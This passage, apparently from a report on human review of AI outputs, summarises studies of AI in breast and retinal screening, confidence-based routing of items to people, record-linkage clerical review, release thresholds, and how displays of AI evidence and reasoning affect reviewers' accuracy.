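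The totals also depend on how the arbiters treated the AI's flags. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a follow-up analysis of the trial. The arbiters recalled 4.6% of the women whose scans only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. Multiplying these figures shows that about 1% of flags from the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis, twice the share for flags from a single radiologist. The arbiters therefore seem to have held the AI to a stricter standard, and some of the flags they dismissed may have been right. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious made the arbiters more likely to dismiss the AI's flags.

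An Australian evaluation by Marinovich, Wylie and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, was less favourable. It ran an AI on 108,970 past mammograms and simulated its use as one of two readers with arbitration. Recalls fell from 3.38% to 3.14% of women and reading volume fell by 41.4%, but cancers detected also fell, from 6.97 to 6.37 per 1,000. The AI's specificity was 81%, against 97% for the radiologists. It also flagged 0.72 interval cancers per 1,000 women that the radiologists had not found. Whether the combination finds more cancers or fewer depends on how many of those an arbiter would have accepted, which a simulation on old scans cannot establish.

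In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google AI on past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. The women's records covered more than three years after the scan, so the researchers knew of 371 cancers diagnosed only later, either between screenings or at the next one.

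Before arbitration, the radiologist or the AI had flagged about 124 of these later cancers, compared with 51 for two human readers. After arbitration, 31 and 21 remained flagged. The arbiters had removed most of the AI's advantage, and the two workflows ended with similar sensitivity (49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without) and specificity (96.8% and 96.5%).

The arbiters overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, but they often had grounds for doubt. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so its recall was right only by luck. The arbiters could also consult earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. They correctly rejected 74% of the AI's false alarms, and an arbiter who trusted the AI more would have accepted more of them.

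The effect on workload varied with local rules. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which already arbitrated every proposed recall, they rose by 22%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time still fell by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports a similar pattern in a simulation on 275,900 cases, where arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases and human workload fell by 30% to 45%. A programme short of senior staff could still struggle, since arbitration may need its most experienced readers.

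### Errors that arbitration leaves in place

Some workflows have no arbiter, and the second reader makes the final judgement after seeing the first reader's marks. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each scan first, and four other radiologists then reviewed every case.

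The second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong first reading when it came from the AI. With the correctness of the first reading held constant, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI had made more mistakes to begin with, mostly false alarms. The AI's own accuracy was 74.0%, against an average of 84.5% for the radiologists, so review added about seven percentage points to the AI's accuracy and almost nothing to the radiologists'.

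Second readers corrected 19.1% of errors when they were told who had read the scan first, compared with 13.6% when they were not. Their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 correct AI findings of cancer. They corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed. All of them saw the first reader's marks, so the experiment cannot show how many more cancers they would have found without those marks. Cancers were also far more common in the experiment than in ordinary screening, which may have made the readers more alert.

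Blind reading does not remove this asymmetry. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, used 6,904 retinal photographs that three specialists had separately labelled for three diseases. They combined an AI's answer with one specialist's and, where the two disagreed, used another specialist's original label to decide. This amounts to a majority vote among the AI and the two specialists, so swapping the first reader and the arbiter changes the workload but not the result.

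Human readings fell by nearly half, from at least 2.00 per photograph to between 1.02 and 1.11. The next table shows how many of the AI's errors the specialists corrected. It gives a range because the researchers tried three pairs of specialists.

| Disease | AI false alarms corrected | AI misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 230–338 of 358 | 2–20 of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 65–70 of 72 | 17–20 of 37 |
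| Retinal vein occlusion | 490–492 of 492 | 0–1 of 2 |

An AI miss reaches the arbiter only if the first specialist catches it, and the arbiter then has to catch it too. For macular degeneration, where early signs are subtle and the specialists often disagreed, at least one of the two usually missed what the AI had missed. With the least successful pair, 65 of the AI's 67 misses went uncorrected. A false alarm is easier to remove because a correct "no" from either specialist sends it to the other or combines with the other's "no" to outvote the AI.

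The choice of specialists also mattered. One specialist reported macular degeneration in 17.4% of photographs and another in 7.8%, when the true figure was 14.2%. The two combinations of AI and specialists that included the first specialist found 91.6% and 95.0% of cases, compared with 84.5% for the three specialists without the AI. The combination without that specialist found 84.2%, because the other two reported the disease less often and outvoted the AI on cases it had correctly identified. An organisation can therefore lose the benefit of a sensitive AI by pairing it with two people who rarely report a problem.

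Baek and colleagues recommend that each reader record an answer before seeing anyone else's, and that the organisation keep the answers from before and after disclosure. This preserves the disagreements that an arbiter needs.

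## Choosing which items a person sees

Parallel checking removes one of two human readings, but a person still reads every item. Routing lets the AI settle some items alone. The benefits office has so far used a simple rule, in which a caseworker opens whatever the AI flags. A more general rule is to weigh the effort a review takes against the errors it is likely to prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

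Suppose the AI's answer has a calibrated chance *c* of being right, and a person reviewing the same item would be right with probability *h*. A wrong result costs *L* and a review costs *r*. Releasing the AI's answer then costs (1 − *c*)*L* on average. Sending the item to a person costs (1 − *h*)*L* + *r*, because people make mistakes too. The review is worthwhile when

(*h* − *c*)*L* > *r*

which means when *c* is below *h* − *r*/*L*. If *L* is 100, *r* is 4 and *h* is 0.85, the office should send an item to a person whenever *c* is below 0.81. At *c* = 0.75, releasing the answer costs 25 on average and reviewing it costs 19. At *c* = 0.83 the person is still slightly more accurate than the AI, but releasing costs 17 and reviewing costs 19, so the improvement doesn't pay for the reviewer's time.

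In the benefits office, the AI is right on 27% of the records it flags, and the reviewer is right on about 90% of them. Reviewing a flagged record is therefore worthwhile if an error costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a review. The AI is right on 99.8% of the records it clears. A caseworker who caught 80% of the remaining errors and never changed a correct record would raise that accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, so an error would have to cost almost 600 times as much as a review to make the reviews worthwhile. If the caseworker also wrongly changed one correct record in 500, the reviews would add more errors than they removed.

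If an office's staff have time to review only 300 of the 670 flags, they can rank the flags by (*h* − *c*)*L* and review the top 300.

### Measuring accuracy on the items people will receive

The *h* in the formula is the person's accuracy on items with that value of *c*. Their average accuracy on all items is easier to measure, but it can overstate *h* when *c* is low, because items that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Suppose reviewers are right on 85% of all items but only 70% of the ones the AI is unsure about. The correct threshold is then 0.66. An office that used the 85% average would keep the threshold at 0.81 and send people items at *c* = 0.75, where each review raises the expected cost from 25 to 34.

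In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants questions on general knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception. Individual participants were right 43.5% of the time overall. On a set of questions where the AI was least confident, they were right only 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI. A designer who relied on the overall figure would send all the questions in that set to people and expect accuracy on them to rise by about 6 percentage points, but it would fall by about 9.

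The value of *h* also depends on what the reviewer sees. When Xu and colleagues showed participants the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's own. Participants improved by 17 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5 points, which could be due to chance, on those it had got wrong. An office would gain little by paying for such reviews, because people were mostly repeating the AI's correct answers.

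### Clerical review and selective editing

Government statisticians worked on routing decades before language models. When an agency combines two files about the same population, it must decide which pairs of records describe the same person, even though clerks misspell names and people move house. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) proposed three possible decisions for each pair: link, non-link and possible link. Possible links need expensive manual work, so the best rule leaves the fewest of them at given error rates.

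Their method notes which details agree in a pair of records, then divides the probability of that pattern if the records belong to the same person by its probability if they belong to different people. Suppose surnames agree in 95% of true matches and 1% of other pairs, a ratio of 95. Birth years disagree in 4% of true matches and 98% of other pairs, a ratio of about 0.04. If the two details are independent within each group, the ratios can be multiplied, so a pair with the same surname and different birth years scores about 4.

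Pairs that score above an upper threshold become links, and pairs that score below a lower one become non-links. A clerk examines the rest, a step that *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) and other later work call clerical review. A score of 4 would probably fall between the thresholds, because nearly all possible pairs between two large files are of different people, so a pair needs a very high ratio before it is likely to be a match.

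Using Fellegi and Sunter's rule requires specifying tolerable error rates but not costs. A year earlier, Tepping's *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* had used costs in work on the subscriber lists of two magazine publishers. One publisher estimated that wrongly treating an order as an existing subscriber's would cost $6.01, while failing to recognize an existing subscriber's order would cost $2.59. Seeking more information would cost between $0.41 and $1.13. On these figures, the cheapest policy was to link a pair of records if the probability of a match was at least 0.92, reject it below 0.19, and seek more information in between.

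The middle zone is lopsided because a false link is weighted more than twice as heavily as a missed one. A person reviews a pair with an 85% chance of being a match, but not one with an 85% chance of being a non-match. The routing formula can't reflect this difference because it uses a single *L* for both mistakes. If wrongly cutting a household's benefits is worse than missing an overpayment, the benefits office needs separate weights for the two mistakes, and so separate thresholds.

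An error can also do more harm in one item than in another. In selective editing, a statistical office ranks suspect survey values by their likely effect on the total it will publish, and staff check the top of the list first. A simple score multiplies the chance that a value is wrong by its distance from the expected value and by the number of businesses the sampled respondent represents.

Suppose a shop that represents five shops in a survey reports sales of $40,000 when the office expected $4,000, and the figure is 90% likely to be wrong. Its score is 0.9 × 36,000 × 5, or 162,000. A manufacturer that represents only itself reports $52 million when the office expected $50 million, and that figure is 20% likely to be wrong. Its score is 0.2 × 2,000,000, or 400,000. Staff should therefore check the manufacturer first, although its figure is probably correct.

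Selective editing suits offices that publish totals, because the small errors it leaves behind hardly change those totals. A benefits office pays each household according to that household's record, so it could not ignore an error just because it was small relative to the whole programme.

### A fact-checking experiment with five policies

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how people's accuracy changes with the AI's confidence, used the result to design routing policies, and tested those policies. They revised the paper in August 2026 to include a newer model. The task was to classify Wikipedia-based statements as true or false. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against the known answers.

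In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, with a chance of another $20. The researchers used the results to estimate *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI estimate of *x*.

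An AI deciding alone would choose the likelier answer and be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. That probability is *c* in the routing formula, and *V*(*x*) is *h*. When *x* was 0.5, the AI alone would be right 50% of the time, while people were right 62% of the time. When *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people were less accurate than if they had followed the AI. A designer who wants the highest accuracy and treats reviews as free should automate the cases where *x* is near 0 or 1 and send people the rest.

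In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged statements under five policies. The table compares the accuracy the researchers predicted from the first stage with the accuracy they measured, counting the automated statements.

| AI decides alone when its probability is | What the person sees on other statements | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 or above 0.69 | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
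| Below 0.40 or above 0.67 | Only the average for the group | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Never | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Never | One of three averaged probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Never | Only the average for all statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3%, so having people review every statement with the AI's help was no more accurate than full automation. Automating the cases where the AI was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over having people review every statement. It also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20, or to 16 when people did not see the AI's probabilities.

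Automation did better because people gave too little weight to confident AI assessments. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found or thought they knew. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's underuse of the AI's information would add only 0.1. By contrast, the radiologists in Agarwal and Moehring's earlier experiment judged their own ability well and mainly underused the AI. A routing rule based on one group of reviewers may therefore be wrong for another.

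People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. But this had only a small effect on the quality of what they found.

Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining statements added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The AI was unsure about these statements, so its probability gave them little information, and *V*(*x*) was nearly flat across them. A statistical model that combined each person's answer with the AI's probability in the best possible way reached 75.3%, barely above the 74.9% from routing, so an elaborate scheme for merging the two answers would not have been worth the effort on this task.

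The predictions were most clearly off where people had no AI help. Participants scored 68.9% instead of the predicted 67.3%, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easy for them. They scored about 64% on the statements the AI was uncertain about, so here too people did worse on the routed items than on average.

### What changed with a stronger model

Agarwal and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and let it search the web. They ran no new experiment with people. *V*(*x*) describes how people respond to a given probability, so the researchers could combine the original function with the new model's probabilities, using 5,000 of the statements.

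| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Under the best policy, people still receive about one statement in seven, but they add only 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy (0.3 from the table's rounded figures), down from 2.3. Requiring a person to decide every case would now lower accuracy by more than 3 points.

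These figures leave out the cost of a person's time. Dividing the gain by the share of statements sent to people gives about 5 points per review with GPT-4o and about 3 with Sol. If a review costs 4% as much as an error, as assumed earlier, the average review would be worth its cost with GPT-4o but not with Sol. With Sol, the office would do better to send people only the most uncertain statements.

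The estimate for Sol depends on people responding to a probability in the same way whichever model produced it. They might not, because the statements a stronger model is still unsure about could also be harder for people. The researchers also examined 20 cases where Sol disagreed with the answer key and found that 12 had a wrong or ambiguous label. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably well above 86.4%, and some of the apparent room for human correction may come from faulty labels. The participants were members of the public checking neutral facts, so the results give little guidance on how much a specialist would add.

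### When confidence does not find the errors

Routing by confidence works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. An earlier Google DeepMind study had found that routing improved results on fact verification. Xu and colleagues then tested this condition on 1,586 questions from eight datasets. They asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times and took its most common answer. They used 40% of the questions to calibrate its confidence and then choose thresholds, and tested the routing rules on the other 952.

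The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of the human participants was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small for a gain of that size to be distinguished from chance.

There was little to gain from routing, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Perfect routing would have answered about 78% of questions correctly. The actual rules captured about a twentieth of the possible improvement and left at least 93% of the questions with the AI.

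Confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. A standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI's confidence scored about 0.8 on a mixed set of 191 questions, but about 0.5 on three datasets about detecting deception or sabotage. None of the 39 ways of calculating confidence tested on those three datasets did noticeably better.

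Calibration cannot fix this. A calibrated score could give every deception question the same value, the AI's average accuracy of about 77%, just as the AI checking benefits records gave every record a 2% chance of error. The routing rule would then send either all of the questions to a person or none of them.

Even the score of 0.8 on the mixed set is less useful than it looks, because it only shows where the AI is likely to be wrong. The formula uses the difference between *h* and *c*, which also depends on where people are likely to be right.

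The type of item may be a better signal than confidence. In one of the deception datasets, people caught attempts to coax personal details out of someone, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest sending each type of item to whichever checker is good at catching it. They identified these patterns by reading the disagreements afterwards, so the rule would need testing on new cases.

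People can also write the rules themselves. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 online workers explored how a model judged online comments and chose keywords for which they trusted it. The model could then act only on comments containing those keywords. The workers' rules made the model's reports of toxic comments more accurate. When the model had been trained on comments like the ones it was judging, the combination also did better than keyword rules used without AI. When it had been trained on different comments, the rules helped but could not make up for the weaker model. This method limits which items a model acts on, but it does not find the errors the model makes on those items.

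### Setting a release threshold with a guarantee

An organisation may know what error rate it can tolerate even if it does not know *h* and cannot put a price on errors. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, show how to choose a threshold that meets such a limit. In their workflow, one AI writes an answer and another scores it and suggests improvements. The first AI can revise its answer for up to ten rounds. The workflow releases the first answer whose score reaches the threshold, and sends the task to a person if none does.

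Before using the workflow, the organisation runs it on pilot tasks and has experts judge the answers it would have released. For each possible rule, a statistical test gives the probability of finding so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. If the limit is 5% and experts find no errors in 45 answers, that probability is 0.95⁴⁵, or just under 10%. An organisation willing to take a 10% risk of approving a bad rule could approve this one.

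Comparing several rules requires stronger evidence, because one of them might look safe by luck. Cho and Sun correct for this, then choose the passing rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, people handle everything. The guarantee does not require the AI's scores to be calibrated, because the experts' judgements provide the evidence.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a 5% error limit. They used corrected benchmark answers in place of the experts' judgements. After ten rounds, 11% of the AI's answers were still wrong, so releasing everything would have exceeded the limit. A shortcut, releasing an answer once the second AI had given high scores several rounds in a row, also exceeded it. With minimum scores of 0.90 or 0.95, the shortcut released 77% to 87% of answers, of which 5.7% to 8.2% were wrong.

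The method instead came to select a rule that releases an answer as soon as it receives a perfect score. This rule released 25% of the answers in the test set, and 1.2% of those were wrong. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved the rule in only 3 of 30 trial runs and released nothing in the others, but with 5,000 it approved the rule in 29 of 30.

If judging an answer took an expert as long as answering the question, an organisation would have to handle about 20,000 further questions before the time saved made up for the time spent on 5,000 evaluations. Judging may well be quicker, and a more accurate AI would need fewer evaluations. In Cho and Sun's simulations, reaching a target level of automation took 600 evaluations when the error rate was 5 percentage points below the limit, and 16,300 when it was 1 point below.

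The guarantee covers only the error rate among released answers. People might make more errors than the limit allows on the tasks they receive, or they might have made fewer errors than the AI on the tasks whose answers it released. The guarantee also depends on both AIs staying the same and future tasks resembling the pilot ones, so an organisation that updated its model would need to repeat the evaluation.

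### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

Routing can also determine how many people look at an item. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this idea, and Gommers and colleagues published its final results in January 2026. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all others went to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

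A version of the routing formula applies here. If one reader is right with probability *h*₁ and two readers with probability *h*₂, the second reading is worthwhile when (*h*₂ − *h*₁)*L* is greater than *r*. Cancers are so rare among low-scoring scans that a second reader can seldom improve the result.

About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial reported. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and false positives did not rise significantly.

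Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents harm later, so the trial also counted interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that these were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference could be due to chance, and that sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher. The trial is good evidence that this workflow saves labour without missing more cancers, and weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

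The trial does not show the effect of routing alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave the radiologists decision support. Removing a reader from most scans is very unlikely to have increased the number of cancers found, so the increase probably came from that support, or from radiologists looking harder at scans they knew to be high-risk.

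*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 both to 87% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening and to 45% of interval cancers. The Swedish rule would have sent the other 13% of screen-detected cancers to one reader, who might have missed some that a second reader caught. The other 55% of interval cancers are weaker evidence against the rule, because ordinary screening had already passed those scans.

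### Sampling the items that nobody sees

In MASAI a radiologist still looked at every scan, but in the benefits office nobody opens the 9,330 cleared records, so the value of *c* for them has to come from an earlier test. If employers change the format of their pay stubs and the AI starts to misread them, *c* will fall, but the routing rule will still use the old value.

The remedy is to send people a random sample of the items that the rule would otherwise release. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) recommends this for record linkage, with pairs sampled densely near the thresholds and sparsely elsewhere for monitoring. Reviewing pairs near a threshold shows whether the threshold is in the right place, and the sparse sample can reveal errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

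The office has to record each item's chance of selection. If it opens every flagged record and one in 50 of the cleared ones, each error found among the cleared records represents about 50 errors. Adding the two sets of errors without weighting them would greatly understate the errors among the cleared records.

The same sample can keep *h* up to date if a second person, or later evidence such as an interview with the household, establishes the right answer. The office can then compare the AI and the caseworker on the same records and move the threshold when either becomes more or less accurate. The sample has to include records where the AI's confidence is very high, because a rule based on confidence would never send those to a person for review.

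## What the reviewer is shown

Once a routing rule has sent a record to a caseworker, the benefits office must decide what to show beside it on the screen. By then the AI has usually found the relevant passages, compared them, reasoned about the difference, reached a verdict and attached a confidence score. The office can show all or part of this, and the choice affects how many errors the caseworker catches.

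### From source passages to a confidence score

Suppose a pay stub shows monthly wages of $1,840 and someone has typed $1,480 into the system. The table lists five things a display can contain, ordered from least to most leading.

| Display | Example | What the reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages | The pay stub next to the wage entry | Find any conflict and decide whether it matters |
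| Highlighted conflict | The same, with both figures marked | Decide whether the conflict is an error |
| Reasoning | "The stub covers a full month, so the figures should match" | Test each step against the file |
| Verdict | "Likely error" | Trust it or redo the check |
| Confidence score | "Likely error, 80%" | Decide how much weight to give the verdict |

Source passages and highlights save the reviewer the work of searching. Showing the AI's reasoning also gives the reviewer an argument to test, which a bare verdict does not.

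Highlights can mislead reviewers, because people may neglect whatever is not highlighted. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, describes a test in which 92 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Heatmaps marking suspicious areas improved accuracy only when the AI suggestion was right, and tended to promote over-diagnosis when it was wrong.

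A reviewer could misread a verdict of "unsure" as "probably fine". In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked Americans about 40 political headlines, some with fact checks from ChatGPT. People who saw an "unsure" verdict on a false headline were 9 percentage points more likely to believe it than people who saw no fact check. Only two false headlines received that verdict, and the participants were ordinary readers.

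### When an explanation is worth checking

Designers often add explanations to help people notice when the AI is wrong. In their review, Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. They did not pool the results into an average effect, and they say their search missed several relevant studies.

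In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that these disappointing results occur because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If testing an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check.

A simplified version of this idea fits in one line. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* the reviewer's own loss from accepting an error, *t* the effort of doing the task unaided and *e* the effort of testing the explanation. If a check always finds the error, it is worthwhile when it takes less effort than *qL*. The explanation therefore changes what the reviewer does only when

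*e* < *qL* < *t*

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and accepting an error is as bad for the reviewer as losing 30 minutes of work, so *qL* is 6 minutes. If redoing the task takes 10 minutes and testing the explanation takes 1, the reviewer will check the AI's answer with the explanation but would have trusted it without one. If redoing the task takes only 4 minutes, the reviewer would have checked even without the explanation. If redoing the task takes 10 minutes and testing the explanation takes 9, the reviewer won't check with or without it.

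Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Online participants had to find the real exit among four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small mazes, drawing the route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In medium ones, any reduction could have been due to chance. In the largest mazes, which were laborious to solve by hand, the drawn route clearly reduced over-reliance. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right") did not, because it took a lot of effort to follow. When the drawn route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, which fits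 the inequality because a higher reward raises *L*.

Explanations had an advantage in the mazes, because every wrong one contained a visible mistake. A mistake is also easy to see on the marked pay stub, where a reviewer can compare two figures in seconds. But an AI could also argue that two adults form one household by quoting the file accurately and leaving out the lease that shows otherwise. The reviewer would see nothing wrong on the screen and would have to read the file to find the problem.

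### Ten ways to show the same fact check

The most detailed comparison of displays comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). This Google DeepMind study found the benefit from routing that Xu and colleagues later tested on other tasks. It used 1,918 sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, with three voting on each.

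The AI checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online participants without help were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote, though the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones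 might be smaller.

They then gave sentences with low AI confidence to ten new groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw a debate. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of these groups. The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and was not itself published.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
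|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with quotes were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Search results without the selected quotes made little difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but it also led them to get many answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

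Showing people only the AI's verdict did not cause statistically significant over-reliance, although they were less accurate on the AI's errors than without help. Adding a confidence score to the verdict did cause it, and so did adding reasoning and quotes. The experiment does not establish why, but one plausible reason is that the claims, sources and chain of argument in the reasoning make a wrong verdict look well supported. The confidence scores were low for all 280 sentences, which should have made people rely on the AI less. They ranged only from 50% to 62%, so they gave people almost no help in telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

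Quotes may be safer because they can help even when the AI's verdict is wrong. The AI might find the right passage but misread it, and a person who sees only the passage can still read it correctly. That person also has to reach their own conclusion, which has some of the effect of cognitive forcing. Every display made people slower than working without help, so the benefit did not come from saving time. The quotes seem to have improved the checking itself, which the maze account does not cover.

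The best display also depends on which items people receive. The version with reasoning and verdicts scored about 7 points higher than quotes alone when the AI was right and about 19 points lower when it was wrong. By the formula used earlier to compare AI-first and human-first workflows, that version is better only when the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences but on only 60.5% of those the routing rule sent to people. An office that tested displays on all its records could therefore choose one that does harm on the records its staff see.

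In the debate display, people saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. This prevented over-reliance, but it did not help people when the AI was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people without help. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the debate because it had twice as much text as the next longest display. They had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and doing so might make the debate more helpful.

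### Why the help stopped working

The researchers next ran the quotes display with more people so that they could take majority votes. The votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked without help. The 89.3% figure was measured earlier, however, and anyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join the later run, so its participants had more practice.

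A third round suggests that practice explains much of the difference. People working without help were now right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, slightly more than the 73.3% that less practised people had reached with quotes. The next table shows the whole system's accuracy in this round, with majority votes on the sentences sent to people.

| What practised people saw | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
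|---|---|
| No AI output | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This is probably because practised people had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI could add only its conclusions. About 40% of its conclusions on these sentences were wrong.

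Experienced staff probably resemble the third group more than the first, so a trial with new recruits could favour a display that would hold the same people back a year later. The result also means that the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% does not measure the effect of the display alone, although the comparison between groups in the second round is good evidence that quotes helped people with little practice.

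### Showing the AI's steps

Breaking an answer into parts is another way to make it easier to check. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 online participants and ten claims based on Wikipedia, each containing three smaller facts. An AI built from two older language models checked the three facts separately and combined the results. It was right on seven of the ten claims.

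Everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. One group saw only the AI's final verdict. A second also saw its three steps and its answer to each. A third had to judge the three facts using the documents the AI had retrieved before seeing the AI's answers. A fourth did the same and also rated how useful each document was. The first two columns of figures below are averages calculated from the published results for each claim.

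| What people did | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) | All 10 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the verdict only | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Also saw the AI's steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Worked through the steps first | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Also rated each document | 74% | 32% | 62% |

The average across all four groups was 66%, below the AI's 70%. Only the group shown the simplest display reached the AI's level.

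Seeing the AI's steps made people more likely to accept its wrong verdicts. When people worked through the steps first, this effect disappeared, but they rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts. He et al. report that the multi-step version can do better when the AI is misleading. It did better on two of the three claims the AI got wrong but much worse on the third, so on average it matched the simplest display. Three claims are too few to show whether the multi-step version helps when the AI is misleading.

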